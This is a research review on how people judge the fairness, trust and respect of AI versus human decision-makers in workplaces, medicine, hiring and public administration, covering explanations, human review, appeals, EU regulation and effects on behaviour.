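Participants gave higher ratings for respect (3.29 against 3.06) and trust (3.31 against 2.98) to an AI that gave them good news, such as a promotion, than to a human manager who gave them bad news. They found the two about equally appropriate. But they found good news from the AI more dehumanising than bad news from the manager (3.42 against 3.05).

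The respect result is less certain, because by the same rough calculation the 0.23-point difference is only about two standard errors. The paper lists all such differences as highly significant (p < .001), which would be possible only if its control variables, such as people's general trust in technology, removed much of the variation in ratings.

Participants also explained their ratings in their own words. When a manager had decided in their favour, 87% of the themes in their comments were positive, most often that the decision used relevant data or that the outcome was fair. When an AI had decided in their favour, 53% were positive and 33% negative. One participant who got good news from a manager wrote, "I deserved it". Yalcin's team thinks this reaction comes more easily when a human makes the decision.

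The comparison was hard for the AI because the human was the participant's direct manager, who in real life would know their work, whereas the HR manager in Choi and Chao's study could have been a stranger. Recognition from a manager one sees every day probably means more.

### The same questions in medicine

Much of the same team asked 478 people in the role of patients almost the same questions in *Medical AI and human dignity* (Formosa, Rogers and colleagues, 2022). In some scenarios, either a healthcare professional or an AI app decided whether the patient would get a scarce kidney or ventilator. In others, the professional or app determined whether the patient had an anxiety disorder, an eye disease or skin cancer.

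| Average respect rating (1–5) | Human, favourable | AI, favourable | Human, unfavourable | AI, unfavourable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney or ventilator | 3.55 | 3.37 | 3.06 | 2.80 |
| Diagnosis | 3.69 | 3.39 | 3.55 | 3.14 |

The outcome mattered more than the decision-maker in decisions about who got a kidney or ventilator, but less in diagnosis. The researchers counted receiving a diagnosis, even of skin cancer, as the favourable outcome because it explains the patient's symptoms. Many participants presumably had mixed feelings about this, which may be why the outcome made so little difference in diagnosis.

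The human's lead was slightly smaller after good news than after bad, though this could easily be chance. The difference from the workplace result probably isn't chance, since the two interactions are about 0.55 points apart and the standard error of that gap is about 0.2. Yalcin's explanation can account for this difference, because a human can recognise the merit of an employee who gets a bonus or a promotion, but nobody earns a diagnosis or a donated kidney.

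Patients rated the human better than the AI on trust and dehumanisation in all four comparisons, so the AI's disadvantage on these measures doesn't depend on who gets credit for good news.

### Tasks for people and tasks for machines

Before researchers began to vary the outcome, many looked to the task to explain people's judgments. *Understanding perception of algorithmic decisions* (Lee, 2018) reported an influential early experiment with 228 Americans on Mechanical Turk in September 2016. Each participant read about a worker and rated from 1 to 7 how fair it was that a manager or an algorithm made a decision about him.

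| Average fairness rating | Manager | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Assigning maintenance work | 6.21 | 5.90 |
| Scheduling café shifts | 3.96 | 3.61 |
| Choosing applicants for interviews | 5.78 | 4.20 |
| Evaluating call-centre work | 6.11 | 3.39 |

Lee chose the first two tasks as "mechanical" and the other two as needing "human" skills. Participants thought the algorithm was less fair than a manager at the human tasks. Lee had predicted the opposite because these tasks leave more room for bias, which is close to Choi and Chao's reasoning. Participants said that a manager had the authority and skill to judge people, and doubted that a computer could assess tone of voice or other things that are hard to quantify. Software has become far better at this since 2016, so people who read the same scenario today might be less doubtful.

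The hiring and evaluation scenarios did not include the result. Participants read that the manager or algorithm "evaluates his performance" but not whether the evaluation was good. Lee's large differences therefore concern who ought to do the job rather than how people feel about a decision they have received. The scheduling scenario did include an unpleasant outcome, as the worker was called in with a few hours' notice. Participants gave both decision-makers low ratings, and most of their complaints were about the short notice.

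Later research suggests that the type of task matters less. In the German allocation experiment, fairness ratings differed by only about a tenth of a point depending on how mechanical the task seemed. Bankins and colleagues found no significant differences in average ratings between the six personnel functions they studied.

### The average of 53 studies

The meta-analysis by Moritz and colleagues combined 365 effect sizes from 73 samples. Moritz's (2025) dissertation, *Four essays on reactions to algorithmic decision-making and their boundary conditions*, includes an earlier version and gives detailed results. Each effect size is a correlation between ratings and who decided, with human coded as 0 and algorithm as 1, so a negative value means that people rated the algorithm lower than the human. The last column below converts each correlation r to a gap in standard deviations using 2r/√(1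 − r²), which assumes two groups of equal size.

| Reaction | Average correlation | Human's lead in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Interactional justice | −.21 | 0.43 |
| Trust | −.20 | 0.41 |
| Attractiveness of the organisation | −.16 | 0.32 |
| Procedural justice | −.14 | 0.28 |
| Fairness | −.13 | 0.26 |

The human's lead over the algorithm was largest for interactional justice, but the estimates are too uncertain to establish that it was larger than the lead for procedural justice. Negative emotions did not differ significantly between the human and the algorithm.

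Results vary a lot around these averages. For fairness, the dissertation's estimates of variation within and between studies together imply that the true correlations have a standard deviation of about .23 around their average of −.13. If the true correlations follow a bell curve, nearly three in ten are positive, meaning that people found the algorithm fairer in those cases even though they favoured the human on average.

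Moritz and colleagues tested five possible reasons for the variation:

- Extent of the decision: the average correlation was −.16 when the algorithm decided alone and −.04 when it supported a human.
- Type of interaction: it was −.14 when people were simply subject to the algorithm's decision and −.04 when they worked with it.
- Task: interviews (−.17), screening (−.15) and career development (−.18) did not differ significantly. Moritz suggests that the tasks may have been too similar, since all of them came from personnel management.
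- Personal impact: the difference between people who were directly affected by the decision (−.14) and those who were not (−.10) was not significant.
- Role: applicants (−.14), employees (−.13) and HR professionals (−.07) did not differ significantly.

The first two differences were significant, but only at about p = .03, and it would not be surprising to get one such result by chance in five tests. None of the five tests examined outcome favourability, so the averages combine reactions to good news, bad news and scenarios like Lee's that give no result.

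Another essay in the dissertation did vary the outcome, in an experiment in which 483 participants were accepted or rejected for a job. Rejected participants trusted the algorithm less than accepted ones, but the difference was not significant.

### Testing the gain-and-loss explanation

Choi and Chao suggest that people with something to gain, such as job applicants, distinguish between AI and human decision-makers mainly after good news, while people with something to lose, such as employees, do so mainly after bad news. The studies that varied the outcome can test this idea. "Human ahead" means that people reacted better to the human, so for dehumanisation it means the human had a lower score.

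| Study | Relationship | Measure | After a favourable decision | After an unfavourable decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choi and Chao (disputes) | Intern or employee | Fairness and impartiality | Human slightly ahead, possibly by chance | AI ahead |
| Lochner and colleagues | Employee | Positive feelings | Human ahead | No clear difference |
| Bankins and colleagues | Mostly employee | Respect | Human ahead | No clear difference |
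| Bankins and colleagues | Mostly employee | Trust, dehumanisation | Human ahead | Human ahead |
| Yalcin and colleagues | Applicant for a loan or membership | View of the company | Human ahead | Little or no difference |
| *Applicants’ Fairness Perceptions of Algorithm-Driven Hiring Procedures* | Job applicant | Fairness | Human ahead | Human ahead |
| Garvey and colleagues | Customer | Satisfaction, likelihood of buying | Human ahead | AI ahead |
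| Esch and colleagues (topic allocation) | Student | Fairness | No difference | No difference |
| Formosa and colleagues | Patient | Trust, dehumanisation | Human ahead | Human ahead |

Choi and Chao's idea fits Yalcin's applicants, who distinguished between AI and human decision-makers mainly after favourable decisions. Among employees, it fits only those in Choi and Chao's own research. In Lochner's and Bankins's experiments, employees' reactions to AI and human decision-makers also differed more after favourable decisions, at least in their feelings and in how respected they felt.

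The meta-analysis provides a second test of this idea. On average, applicants and employees preferred the human almost equally (−.14 and −.13), and the 95% confidence interval for employees (−.20 to −.05) excludes a preference for the AI. If the idea were right, applicants should prefer the human on average, because they care who decides mainly when the human has the advantage, while employees should prefer the AI or at least prefer the human less.

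A different version of the idea might still hold. For an employee, a dismissal is a loss, but a missed training course is a missed gain. Bankins and colleagues covered both, but they reported only that average ratings did not differ between functions, which doesn't show whether the gap between AI and manager ratings differed.

### Why the studies can all be roughly right

Several of these studies agree on more than the table suggests. In the experiments by Choi and Chao, Lochner, Bankins, Yalcin and Garvey, good news raised people's opinion of a human more than their opinion of an AI, or bad news lowered their opinion of the human more. The studies disagree about how the two compare after bad news.

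In Choi and Chao's disputes, the human scored about 0.5 standard deviations below the AI after bad news and about 0.2 above it after good news. On Bankins's respect ratings, the manager scored about 0.1 above the AI after bad news and about 0.5 above it after good news. Adding roughly half a standard deviation to the human's score in both of Choi and Chao's conditions would produce a pattern close to Bankins's.

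The choice of question can shift scores by nearly that much. After an unfavourable decision, Bankins's participants rated the manager better than the AI by about 0.1 standard deviations on respect, 0.2 on trust, and more than 0.5 on appropriateness and dehumanisation, although the same people were judging the same decisions. Choi and Chao asked mostly about bias and impartiality, and Bankins and colleagues asked about neither. An employee who loses a bonus may think, without contradicting herself, that the AI was more impartial than her manager would have been and that it treated her like an object.

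The question can't be the whole explanation, because applicants in the four hiring studies rated the human as fairer after both outcomes. Suspicion of the human's motives may matter too. Choi and Chao's participants had lost to a rival, whereas Bankins's participants had no rival and read that the decision was based on specified data. That explanation would also fit Claudy's finding that people choose an AI when they expect the human to be prejudiced against them.

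Researchers could test both explanations in one experiment. A manager or an AI would grant or refuse each participant a bonus, and half of the participants would learn that the manager is friends with a rival for the bonus. Everyone would rate how impartial and respectful the decision-maker was. If motives matter, the friendship should widen the AI's lead on impartiality after a refusal. If the type of question matters, the AI should score lower on respect than on impartiality with or without the friendship.

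Garvey and colleagues advise companies to let AI deliver bad news to customers and have people deliver good news. The workplace evidence gives employers little reason to copy this. Bankins's participants trusted an AI's refusal less than a manager's and found it more dehumanising, although it might seem more impartial. Employees would also soon notice that only refusals came from the software, and would then be unlikely to keep believing that it had no motives.

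## Explanations, human review and appeals

An employer that lets an AI turn people down can explain the decision, have a person check it, or let the employee challenge it. The theories about unwelcome decisions predict that each of these steps will make the decision seem fairer, with a larger effect after a refusal than after a promotion. Many experiments support the first prediction, but few can test the second because most show every participant the same outcome or none at all.

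### Explaining a disappointing grade

In *How Much Information?*, Kizilcec (2016) tested both predictions with real grades. Learners in an online course wrote an essay, graded it themselves and received grades from other learners. An algorithm combined the peer grades and corrected them for harsh, lenient or inaccurate graders. Each of the 103 learners then saw their final grade with one of three randomly assigned messages. The shortest gave only the grade and attributed it to their peers. The middle one explained that a statistical procedure had adjusted for the graders' bias and accuracy. The longest also listed the individual peer grades and explained how the algorithm had adjusted them.

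Kizilcec counted learners as disappointed if they had graded their own essay more than two points above the final grade. All learners rated how well they understood the grading, how fair and how accurate it was, and how much they trusted their peers to grade fairly. Kizilcec treats the average of these four ratings as a measure of trust in the system, and the table shows it on a scale from 0 to 6.

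| | Grade only | With explanation | With explanation and peer grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade lower than expected | 3.02 | 3.72 | 2.77 |
| Grade about as expected | 4.18 | 3.70 | 3.89 |

When learners saw only their grade, disappointed learners trusted the system 1.16 points less than the others. Adding an explanation removed this gap, but also showing the peer grades brought it back. The interaction was significant (p = .035), making this one of the few direct demonstrations that an explanation can reduce the effect of bad news on trust.

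However, the gap closed because trust was 0.70 points higher with the explanation among disappointed learners and 0.48 points lower among the rest. By a rough calculation from the published averages, neither change is significant on its own (t is about 1.8 and −1.7), but the 0.95-point drop among disappointed learners who also saw the peer grades probably is (t is about −2.3). The study therefore gives better evidence that too much detail can reduce trust than that a short explanation restores it.

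Besides describing a procedure, the middle message told learners that the algorithm corrects for harsh graders, which is what someone with a low grade wants to hear. Learners understood the grading less well after the longest message than after the middle one. Understanding was one of the four questions used to measure trust, so some of the drop in "trust" may be confusion. The study also randomised which message learners saw, but not whether they were disappointed.

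Esch and colleagues' experiment, which randomly assigned outcomes to a much larger sample, found that neither a short nor a long explanation made any difference after good or bad news. The two results are hard to reconcile unless explanations help only when they answer the disappointed person's complaint.

### What the reasons have to contain

Researchers at a Max Planck institute in Bonn tested that idea with letters from public authorities. Henning and Langenbach (2024), in *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, showed 4,250 German adults three refusals. An asylum seeker wanted to move to Hamburg to be near his sister, a mother wanted a bilingual daycare place near her home, and a graduate wanted to study for a master's degree in psychology. Either an official had signed the letter, or a notice stated that the decision was fully automated. The letters gave one of five kinds of reasons,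 which in the daycare case were:

- No reasons: the mother learned only that she had not got a place.
- Empty reasons: the authority had followed the applicable regulations.
- A general rule: places depend on the capacity of the centres that parents choose.
- A counterfactual explanation: the rule, plus the information that she could have had an offer if she had considered centres further away.
- A causal explanation: the rule, plus the information that the centres she had chosen were full.

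Participants rated, from 1 to 7, how fair the decision was and how appropriately the authority had treated the applicant. The table shows the average of the two ratings across all three cases.

| Reasons in the letter | Official decides | Software decides |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.22 | 2.66 |
| Empty | 3.63 | 2.94 |
| General rule | 3.60 | 3.13 |
| Counterfactual | 3.98 | 3.76 |
| Causal | 4.04 | 3.87 |

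(These averages are calculated from the paper's appendix, which appears to have swapped the last two figures for software. The table follows the main text.)

Reasons about the individual case raised the software's rating by more than a point and the official's by about 0.8 points, cutting the official's lead from 0.56 points to about 0.2. This difference in effect was statistically significant for both kinds of individual reasons. A sentence about the applicant's own circumstances may help software more than an official because readers already assume the official has looked at the file.

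The empty phrase also raised ratings, by 0.41 points for the official and 0.28 for the software, although it gave applicants no new information.

An explanation could seem fair even if the applicant could not act on it. The counterfactual letter told the asylum seeker that he could have moved if his wife or child, rather than his sister, had lived in Hamburg. He could not change this, but participants rated the letter at least as fair as the causal one. In the daycare case, the causal letter scored 0.4 points higher than the counterfactual one, perhaps because the counterfactual letter seems to blame the mother for choosing nearby centres.

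Because every application failed, the experiment can't show whether giving reasons helps more after bad news than after good news. Greenberg's study of pay cuts has the same limitation. Participants were also reading other people's letters, and actual applicants might be harder to satisfy.

People also seem to like explanations that combine different kinds of reasons. In a preliminary study for *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023) showed 58 people five explanations of a refused home loan. The most popular explanation, with 43% of the choices, gave how much each factor had counted for or against the applicant and what would have changed the result. Participants thought it less fair to justify the refusal by pointing to a similar past case.

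Explanations may lead people to see software as fairer than a human decision-maker. In *Perceptions of Fairness and Trustworthiness Based on Explanations* (2022), 200 participants received identical, thorough explanations of a high-stakes decision and rated an automated system as fairer than a human. The gap was larger among people who knew more about AI and was not significant among those who knew little.

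### How much human involvement people want

Organisations can also involve a person before the decision is made. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach (2023), in *Fair Governance With Humans and Machines*, asked 1,598 Americans on Mechanical Turk about four ways of deciding where to send police patrols, whom a school should admit and where to settle refugees. In the first, a human analysed the case and decided alone. In the second, an algorithm made a prediction, but the human always analysed the case too before deciding. In the third, the human usually relied on the algorithm and only sometimes checked. In the fourth, the algorithm decided and nobody could overrule it.

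| Average rating (1–7) | Human alone | Algorithm and full human analysis | Algorithm and light human review | Algorithm alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness: policing | 4.51 | 5.02 | 4.74 | 4.50 |
| Fairness: school admission | 5.15 | 5.29 | 4.86 | 4.70 |
| Fairness: refugees | 5.00 | 5.29 | 4.94 | 4.71 |
| Fairness: all three | 4.89 | 5.20 | 4.84 | 4.64 |
| Perceived accuracy: all three | 4.90 | 5.20 | 5.01 | 4.83 |

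Participants rated the algorithm with full human analysis as fairest overall, 0.31 points above a human alone. They also thought it the most accurate, and this belief statistically accounted for much of its lead. Perceived accuracy did not explain why they rated the algorithm alone as less fair than a human, since they considered the two about equally accurate (the 0.07-point difference was not significant). Making such a system more accurate, or advertising its accuracy, may therefore not remove the objection. However, as in Choi and Chao's mediation analyses, participants rated fairness and accuracy in the same questionnaire, so they may have thought a procedure more accurate because it seemed fair.

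The human's advantage depended on who was deciding. A police officer deciding alone did no better than the algorithm alone, and Hermstrüwer and Langenbach suggest that officers had lost some trust because of police abuses.

Light human review was enough to make the algorithm seem as fair as a human deciding alone, and a newer, larger study had the same result. In *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026), 7,651 participants judged sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions. They saw an algorithm as less fair than a human judge, but the gap disappeared when a human reviewed the algorithm's recommendation, even minimally. Review closed the gap fully among white and conservative participants but only partly among Black liberals. The researchers warn of "human-washing", in which token oversight makes a flawed algorithm look legitimate.

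Participants in Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's study never learned what anyone decided, so it can't show whether human involvement matters more after a refusal. Two experiments described earlier varied both human involvement and the outcome, and neither found the predicted larger effect after a refusal. In one, Lochner and colleagues' hybrid leader had an advantage over the AI only after a favourable decision. In the other, staff review made almost no difference to the Mechanical Turk workers' fairness ratings.

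### Appeals and hearings

People appeal only decisions they dislike, so the prediction seems most obvious for appeals. But none of the experiments on AI decisions named so far has independently varied both the right to appeal and whether the outcome was good or bad.

In their main study, the most thorough on refusals, Yurrita and colleagues asked 267 participants to read about Kim, whose online loan application a bank's algorithm had rejected. They varied whether the bank explained the decision, whether an employee checked cases in which the algorithm was unsure, whether the loan was for a house or a holiday, and whether Kim could contest the result. In one form of appeal, Kim could object and give the same system new information. In the other, a new human reviewer would make a new decision from the original information.

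Each feature affected a different kind of fairness, or none:

| Feature | Affected | Partial eta squared |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation | Informational fairness (the quality of the explanation and information) | .22 |
| Appeal | Procedural fairness | .14 |
| Human check of uncertain cases | No effect on procedural fairness | below .01 |

Procedural fairness predicted participants' ratings of overall fairness better than informational fairness did. Each additional point of procedural fairness was associated with 0.87 more points of overall fairness, compared with 0.27 for informational fairness. Both figures are correlational, but they suggest that an employer who can offer only one of these features should choose the appeal.

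Part of the appeal's effect is nearly true by definition, however, because one of the seven questions about procedural fairness was about whether Kim could appeal. Partial eta squared for that question was .46. The question about having a voice is more informative. On a scale from −3 to 3, participants rated Kim's voice at −1.84 without an appeal, −0.81 with an appeal to the same system and −0.65 with an appeal to a new human. Even with an appeal, participants on average didn't think Kim had much of a say.

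In Yurrita's study, the two forms of appeal did equally well on procedural fairness overall. The human reviewer had an advantage only on the question about ethical standards, in an analysis the researchers had not planned. This is surprising because people who think about appeals in general terms want a human. *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021) analysed responses to a discussion paper on AI and found that most called for the same ways to challenge AI decisions as human ones, with an emphasis on human review.

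The data were about seven times as probable if the human check had no effect as if it had one, but this null result should be interpreted with care. The employee looked only at cases in which the algorithm was unsure, and participants had no indication that Kim's case was one of them. This is a weaker form of human involvement than the full analysis in Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's study, because the employee may never have seen Kim's file. The check also slightly lowered ratings of consistency and freedom from bias, two of Leventhal's rules on which people tend to rate software favourably.

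A hearing lets people have their say before a decision instead of after it. *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) reports two experiments on human and machine judges. According to Hermstrüwer and Langenbach, the scenarios covered a consumer refund, bail and a prison sentence, and participants thought the human judge was fairer. Henning and Langenbach cite the same research as evidence that a right to a hearing can make automated decisions seem fairer. Chen and colleagues conclude that in some circumstances people see a machine judge as no less fair than a human one.

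If people rate even a machine more highly when they get a hearing, they must want a say for some reason besides the respect that group value theory emphasises, such as the chance to correct the record.

### Do people value an appeal for the mistakes it corrects?

If people want appeals to correct mistakes, they should want them more when a system makes more mistakes. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, tested this with 1,919 American job seekers. Each made eight choices between two hiring systems whose features varied at random, including the share of qualified applicants wrongly rejected (10%, 20% or 30%). The table shows how much each feature raised the probability that a participant chose a system.

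| Feature | Increase in percentage points |
|---|---|
| AI suggests, human decides (instead of AI alone) | 28.7 |
| AI screens first, human decides (instead of AI alone) | 25.7 |
| Wrongful rejections cut from 30% to 10% | 28.5 |
| Human re-review after a rejection | 15.6 |
| Option to have a human evaluation from the start | 12.9 |
| Meaningful explanation | 12.8 |
| Independent bias audit | 6.8 |

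The value of an appeal hardly depended on the error rate. The researchers had decided in advance to treat a change of up to 5 points as negligible, and the change for appeals also passed a stricter test with a 3-point limit.

This is far from what would be expected if people valued appeals for correcting errors. Suppose 1,000 qualified people apply and an appeal corrects half of all mistakes. It would help 50 people if the system wrongly rejects 10%, and 150 if it wrongly rejects 30%. Each percentage point of error lowered the chance of participants choosing a system by about 1.4 points, so the appeal should raise that chance by about 7 points in the first case and 21 in the second.

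Participants might have expected most appeals to fail. If they thought an appeal would correct only one mistake in ten, its value would rise by just 3 points, which fits the data. But in that case, correcting mistakes would explain only about 3 of the 15.6 points that an appeal was worth on average, and participants must have valued it mostly for some other reason, perhaps because the possibility of a second look shows respect. This wouldn't follow if they thought that a system with more errors would also handle appeals worse, which Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt can't rule out.

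They contrast their result with Brockner and Wiesenfeld's finding that fair procedures matter most to people with bad outcomes. The two findings are compatible. A high error rate makes a wrongful rejection more likely, but nobody in this study had been wrongly rejected, and people may value an appeal differently once they need it. Participants also chose a system rather than rating its fairness, and real job applicants can seldom choose.

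When an AI screens applicants first, no human sees the ones it rejects, so the human reviewer can't reverse a wrongful rejection. Participants still valued this arrangement almost as much as one in which a human decides every case, and the difference did not grow with the number of wrongful rejections.

### A right that can change the decision

The job seekers' preference for a human who would never see their rejected application raises a problem for every study of these features. Perceived fairness can rise by the same amount whether a feature gives people a way to get a decision changed or only changes how they feel about it.

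The empty reasons in the German letters are a clear example of a message that changes only how the applicant feels. Individual reasons may also be useful, but what an applicant can do with them depends on their content. The rejected graduate learned that she had 8 credit points in one subject and needed 10, which helps her to apply again. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) describes contesting as an attempt to alter a past decision. For that, she would need different information, for example that the university had miscounted her credits. The paper adds that knowing how uncertain a model was about a particular decision can also help.

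In most studies of appeals, participants read that an appeal exists but never file one. This may explain why, in Yurrita and colleagues' data, an appeal raised perceived fairness as much without an explanation as with one, although it is hard to challenge a decision without knowing the reasons for it. If two employers offered the same appeal against an AI's performance rating, and one changed 30 of every 100 challenged ratings while the other changed one, staff who had read only the policy would have no reason to find either employer fairer. Even staff who had appealed might not see the difference at once, since Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt cite a 1990 experiment in which having a say made a procedure seem fairer even when it came too late to affect the decision.

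For that reason, an employer's fairness surveys can't show whether its appeals work. The share of decisions that reviewers change is better evidence, especially if the employer also checks a random sample of cases nobody appealed. A reviewer who never disagrees with the software may be reviewing accurate decisions or approving everything without reading it.

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. Where the law allows such decisions on the basis of consent or a contract, the person can demand human intervention, give their view and contest the result. Yurrita and colleagues note that the GDPR does not explicitly guarantee an explanation. The EU's AI Act provides for one when the system is high-risk, and requires human oversight of certain recruitment software.

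Article 22 covers only decisions that software makes alone, so whether it applies depends on whether a human reviewer really decides. The research on light review suggests that the people affected are poorly placed to judge this, because token review reassures many of them about as much as real review does.

The Platform Work Directive, which the EU adopted in 2024, goes further for people who find work through apps, such as drivers and couriers. *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (The Brussels Times, 2026) lists rights to information about automated systems, to human review of significant decisions and to contest decisions that affect working conditions. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and *Only four EU countries met the deadline* (Stawiska, 2026). The four appear to be Italy, Estonia, Slovakia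 and Lithuania, which are listed with the report *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre* (Haász, 2026). *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) reports that about half of the countries without a law on 1 December were still debating one, and puts the number of people in the EU working through apps at about 43 million. A directive generally binds companies only through national law, so in most of the EU a driver deactivated by an app must still rely mainly on the GDPR.

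## What people do after the decision

Someone who thinks an AI's decision was unfair can appeal, work less, keep suggestions to herself or look for another job. Most of the experiments on AI decisions so far ended with a questionnaire, but Greenberg's study of theft after pay cuts suggests that behaviour matters too. The evidence on behaviour after AI decisions comes from imagined jobs, games with small payments, real job applications and real workplaces. Fairness ratings are associated with behaviour in some of these settings but not in others.

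### Intentions in imagined jobs

People can rate a decision-maker as much less fair without changing what they say they would do. In one experiment in *Applicants’ Fairness Perceptions of Algorithm-Driven Hiring Procedures*, 249 people read a job advert and learned who would screen the applications. On a fairness scale from 0 to 10, they rated screening by the hiring manager at 7.95 and screening by an algorithm at 3.79, but they were about equally likely to say they would apply in either case. However, the paper lists the question about applying among its control variables, so participants may have answered it before they learned who would do the screening.

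Speaking up to a boss is riskier than applying for a job, and people seem to prefer speaking up to an algorithm. *Voice to algorithmic leader instead of human leaders* reports three experiments with 837 people on a Chinese research platform. Participants imagined having either an algorithm or a human as their manager, who set their work, influenced their pay and had asked staff for their opinions. They rated how willing they would be to point out problems on a scale from 1 to 9. In the first experiment, willingness averaged 7.1 with the algorithm and 6.7 with the human.

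In the second, the algorithm had a clear lead when the leader's plan was about sharing out work (7.15 against 6.26) but not when it was about conflict between colleagues (6.96 against 6.63). The researchers conclude that the preference applies only to cognitive tasks, but this conclusion depends on their control variables. The type of leader could itself have affected one of these, which was how well participants thought the leader would handle suggestions. Without the controls, the two leads differ by 0.56 points with a standard error of about 0.42, so the difference could be due to chance.

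The third experiment also measured perceived fairness and psychological safety, the feeling that one can speak up without being punished. The algorithm scored about half a point higher on both. In the researchers' mediation analysis, about a third of the algorithm's effect on willingness to speak passed through perceived fairness (calculated from the published coefficients), and most of the rest passed through safety alone. An employee may therefore speak freely to software because it won't take offence, whether or not she thinks it is fairer.

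Nobody in these experiments actually spoke up, and the leader had invited comments. Nobody had just received a bad decision, either. An employee may see little point in advising software that has refused them a bonus.

### Effort in games with money

In *The impact of process automation on performance*, Strobel (2025) studied effort in a game with 508 people on Mechanical Turk, half playing workers and half managers. Each worker started with 120 points, worth a cent each, and could give any number to a manager, who received double. The points given represented the worker's effort. A worker who gave at least the manager's threshold earned a bonus of 120 points, which the experimenter paid.

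In the ordinary process, the manager set the threshold after seeing how much the worker had given, while in the "automated" process the manager had to set it beforehand, as someone configuring software would. No AI judged anyone, so the experiment is about rigid rules rather than reactions to a machine.

Workers gave 10.7 points less on average under the automated process, but they were almost as likely to say the procedure was fair (81%, compared with 84% of the other workers). A yes-or-no question put to 240 people can miss small differences, and the true gap could be as large as 12 percentage points. Workers' answers also did not predict how much they gave.

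Workers expected a threshold 10.7 points lower under the automated process, although the managers' thresholds did not differ significantly. In Strobel's regressions, workers who expected a threshold one point higher gave 0.5 to 0.6 points more, so the lower expectations could account for about half the drop. However, workers stated their expectations after choosing how much to give, and may have adjusted them to fit. Employees may do less under an automated bonus scheme because they misjudge what it requires, and publishing the threshold would be a cheap way to correct this.

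Strobel also describes a laboratory experiment by Corgnet (2023) that comes closer to the contrast between good and bad news. A human or an algorithm decided which of two workers to dismiss. Workers tended to react more negatively to dismissal by a human. Those who kept their jobs generally performed better when a human had chosen them, though the difference was not significant for most tasks. This pattern resembles the ratings that Choi and Chao collected, but the two decision-makers also followed different rules, since the algorithm always dismissed the less productive worker while the human could choose freely.

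People may also put up with worse terms from an AI, according to *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation* (2025). As in the ultimatum game, though, they may accept a bad deal without thinking it fair.

### Being judged again and again

An employee whom software rates every month can either leave or try to improve. *Understanding Decision Subjects' Engagement with and Perceived Fairness of AI Models* (Gemalmaz and Yin, 2024) reports three experiments that gave 1,497 participants both options. Each played a small business owner applying for loans from a bank that used an AI model. An application cost 50 coins and an approval paid 100. Participants had to apply once and could apply up to nine more times. Before each application they could pay 5 coins for a chance to raise their credit score by one level.

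The fair model approved 15% of applicants with the lowest scores and 85% of those with the highest, regardless of group. The biased model's approval rates were 10 percentage points higher for one group and 10 points lower for the other. After every round, participants saw charts of how the model had treated each group. At the end, they rated its fairness on a scale from 6 to 30.

The table compares participants whose group the model disadvantaged with those judged by the fair model. The brackets are 95% confidence intervals.

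| Experiment | Difference in fairness rating | Difference in number of applications |
|---|---|---|
| Same chance of improving for everyone | −1.41 (−2.78 to −0.11) | 0.08 (−0.88 to 1.01) |
| Improving easier at low scores | −0.63 (−1.94 to 0.61) | −0.79 (−1.78 to 0.19) |
| Improving harder at low scores | −2.14 (−3.35 to −0.89) | 0.12 (−0.70 to 0.97) |
| Groups based on participants' own gender | −1.38 (−2.65 to −0.16) | 0.18 (−0.80 to 1.08) |

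Participants usually noticed that the model was biased against them and rated it lower, but they kept applying and trying to improve their scores about as often. Averaged over the four rows, the disadvantaged group made 0.1 fewer applications, with a confidence interval from about 0.6 fewer to 0.4 more. Participants typically applied six or seven times, so any real effect on how often they applied was small.

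Gemalmaz and Yin found in an earlier experiment (2022) that people's willingness to stay did depend on whether the system favoured their group, but in that experiment people could respond only by quitting. They suggest that the chance to improve in the later experiment made people think more about what they could earn than about fairness.

Self-interested calculation is an incomplete explanation, though. An application was worth its cost only if the chance of approval was at least 50%. In the experiment with equal chances of improving, someone who started at the lowest score had a 15% chance and could expect to gain about 3 points per round by trying to improve, which would still have left her below 50% after ten rounds. Her best financial choice was to stop after the compulsory application, but the published regression implies that such people applied five or six times. They may have misjudged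 the odds or just enjoyed playing.

The experiments had no human loan officer for comparison. Participants also rated fairness only once, so the experiments do not show how opinions change from one decision to the next. The results still support Gemalmaz and Yin's advice not to treat continued use as a sign that people find a system fair. Employees need their wages, so they have more reason than players in a game to keep using a system they dislike.

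### Work assigned by software

*The Impacts of Algorithmic Work Assignment on Fairness Perceptions and Productivity* (Bai, Dai and colleagues, 2022) provides the strongest evidence that perceived fairness can affect work. It reports a 15-day warehouse experiment run with the Chinese retailer Alibaba. The workers were pickers, who collect the items on a list from the aisles. According to UCLA Anderson Review's *Startling Productivity Leap*, half of the 50 workers received their lists from a person, who seemed to have a say in who got what. The other half scanned a barcode and got their lists from a machine. In fact, an algorithm set all the lists by the same rule.

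Workers rated assignment by the algorithm 0.94 to 1.02 standard deviations fairer, a far larger gap than most vignette studies find. They also picked 17.9% faster, or 15.6% after the researchers adjusted for workers' backgrounds, time of day and workload. They were paid by the hour, so they had no immediate financial reason to hurry. The effects lasted beyond the first day, and a second experiment with other warehouse workers had similar results.

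With about 25 workers in each group, the fairness gap could plausibly be anywhere from 0.4 to 1.6 standard deviations, even though the data include nearly 4,500 lists. The two procedures also differed in more than who seemed to decide. One involved a person and the other a scanner, and workers might have picked faster because the scanner made them feel watched. However, the gains were largest among workers who said they were sensitive to fairness, as one would expect if fairness were the reason. In Delve's *The trust-building power of task-assignment algorithms*, Bai attributes the gains to workers' belief in the procedure, not to fairer lists.

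A pick list is also a minor decision, since nobody loses a job or a bonus over it and a worker with a tedious list will soon get another. In many workplaces, management does more than assign tasks, and a worker may think her lists are fair but the pace unreasonable. *Fulfillment of the Work Games* (Cheon and Erickson, 2025) draws on two years of research among Amazon warehouse workers to describe how they react to managers' interventions and productivity demands.

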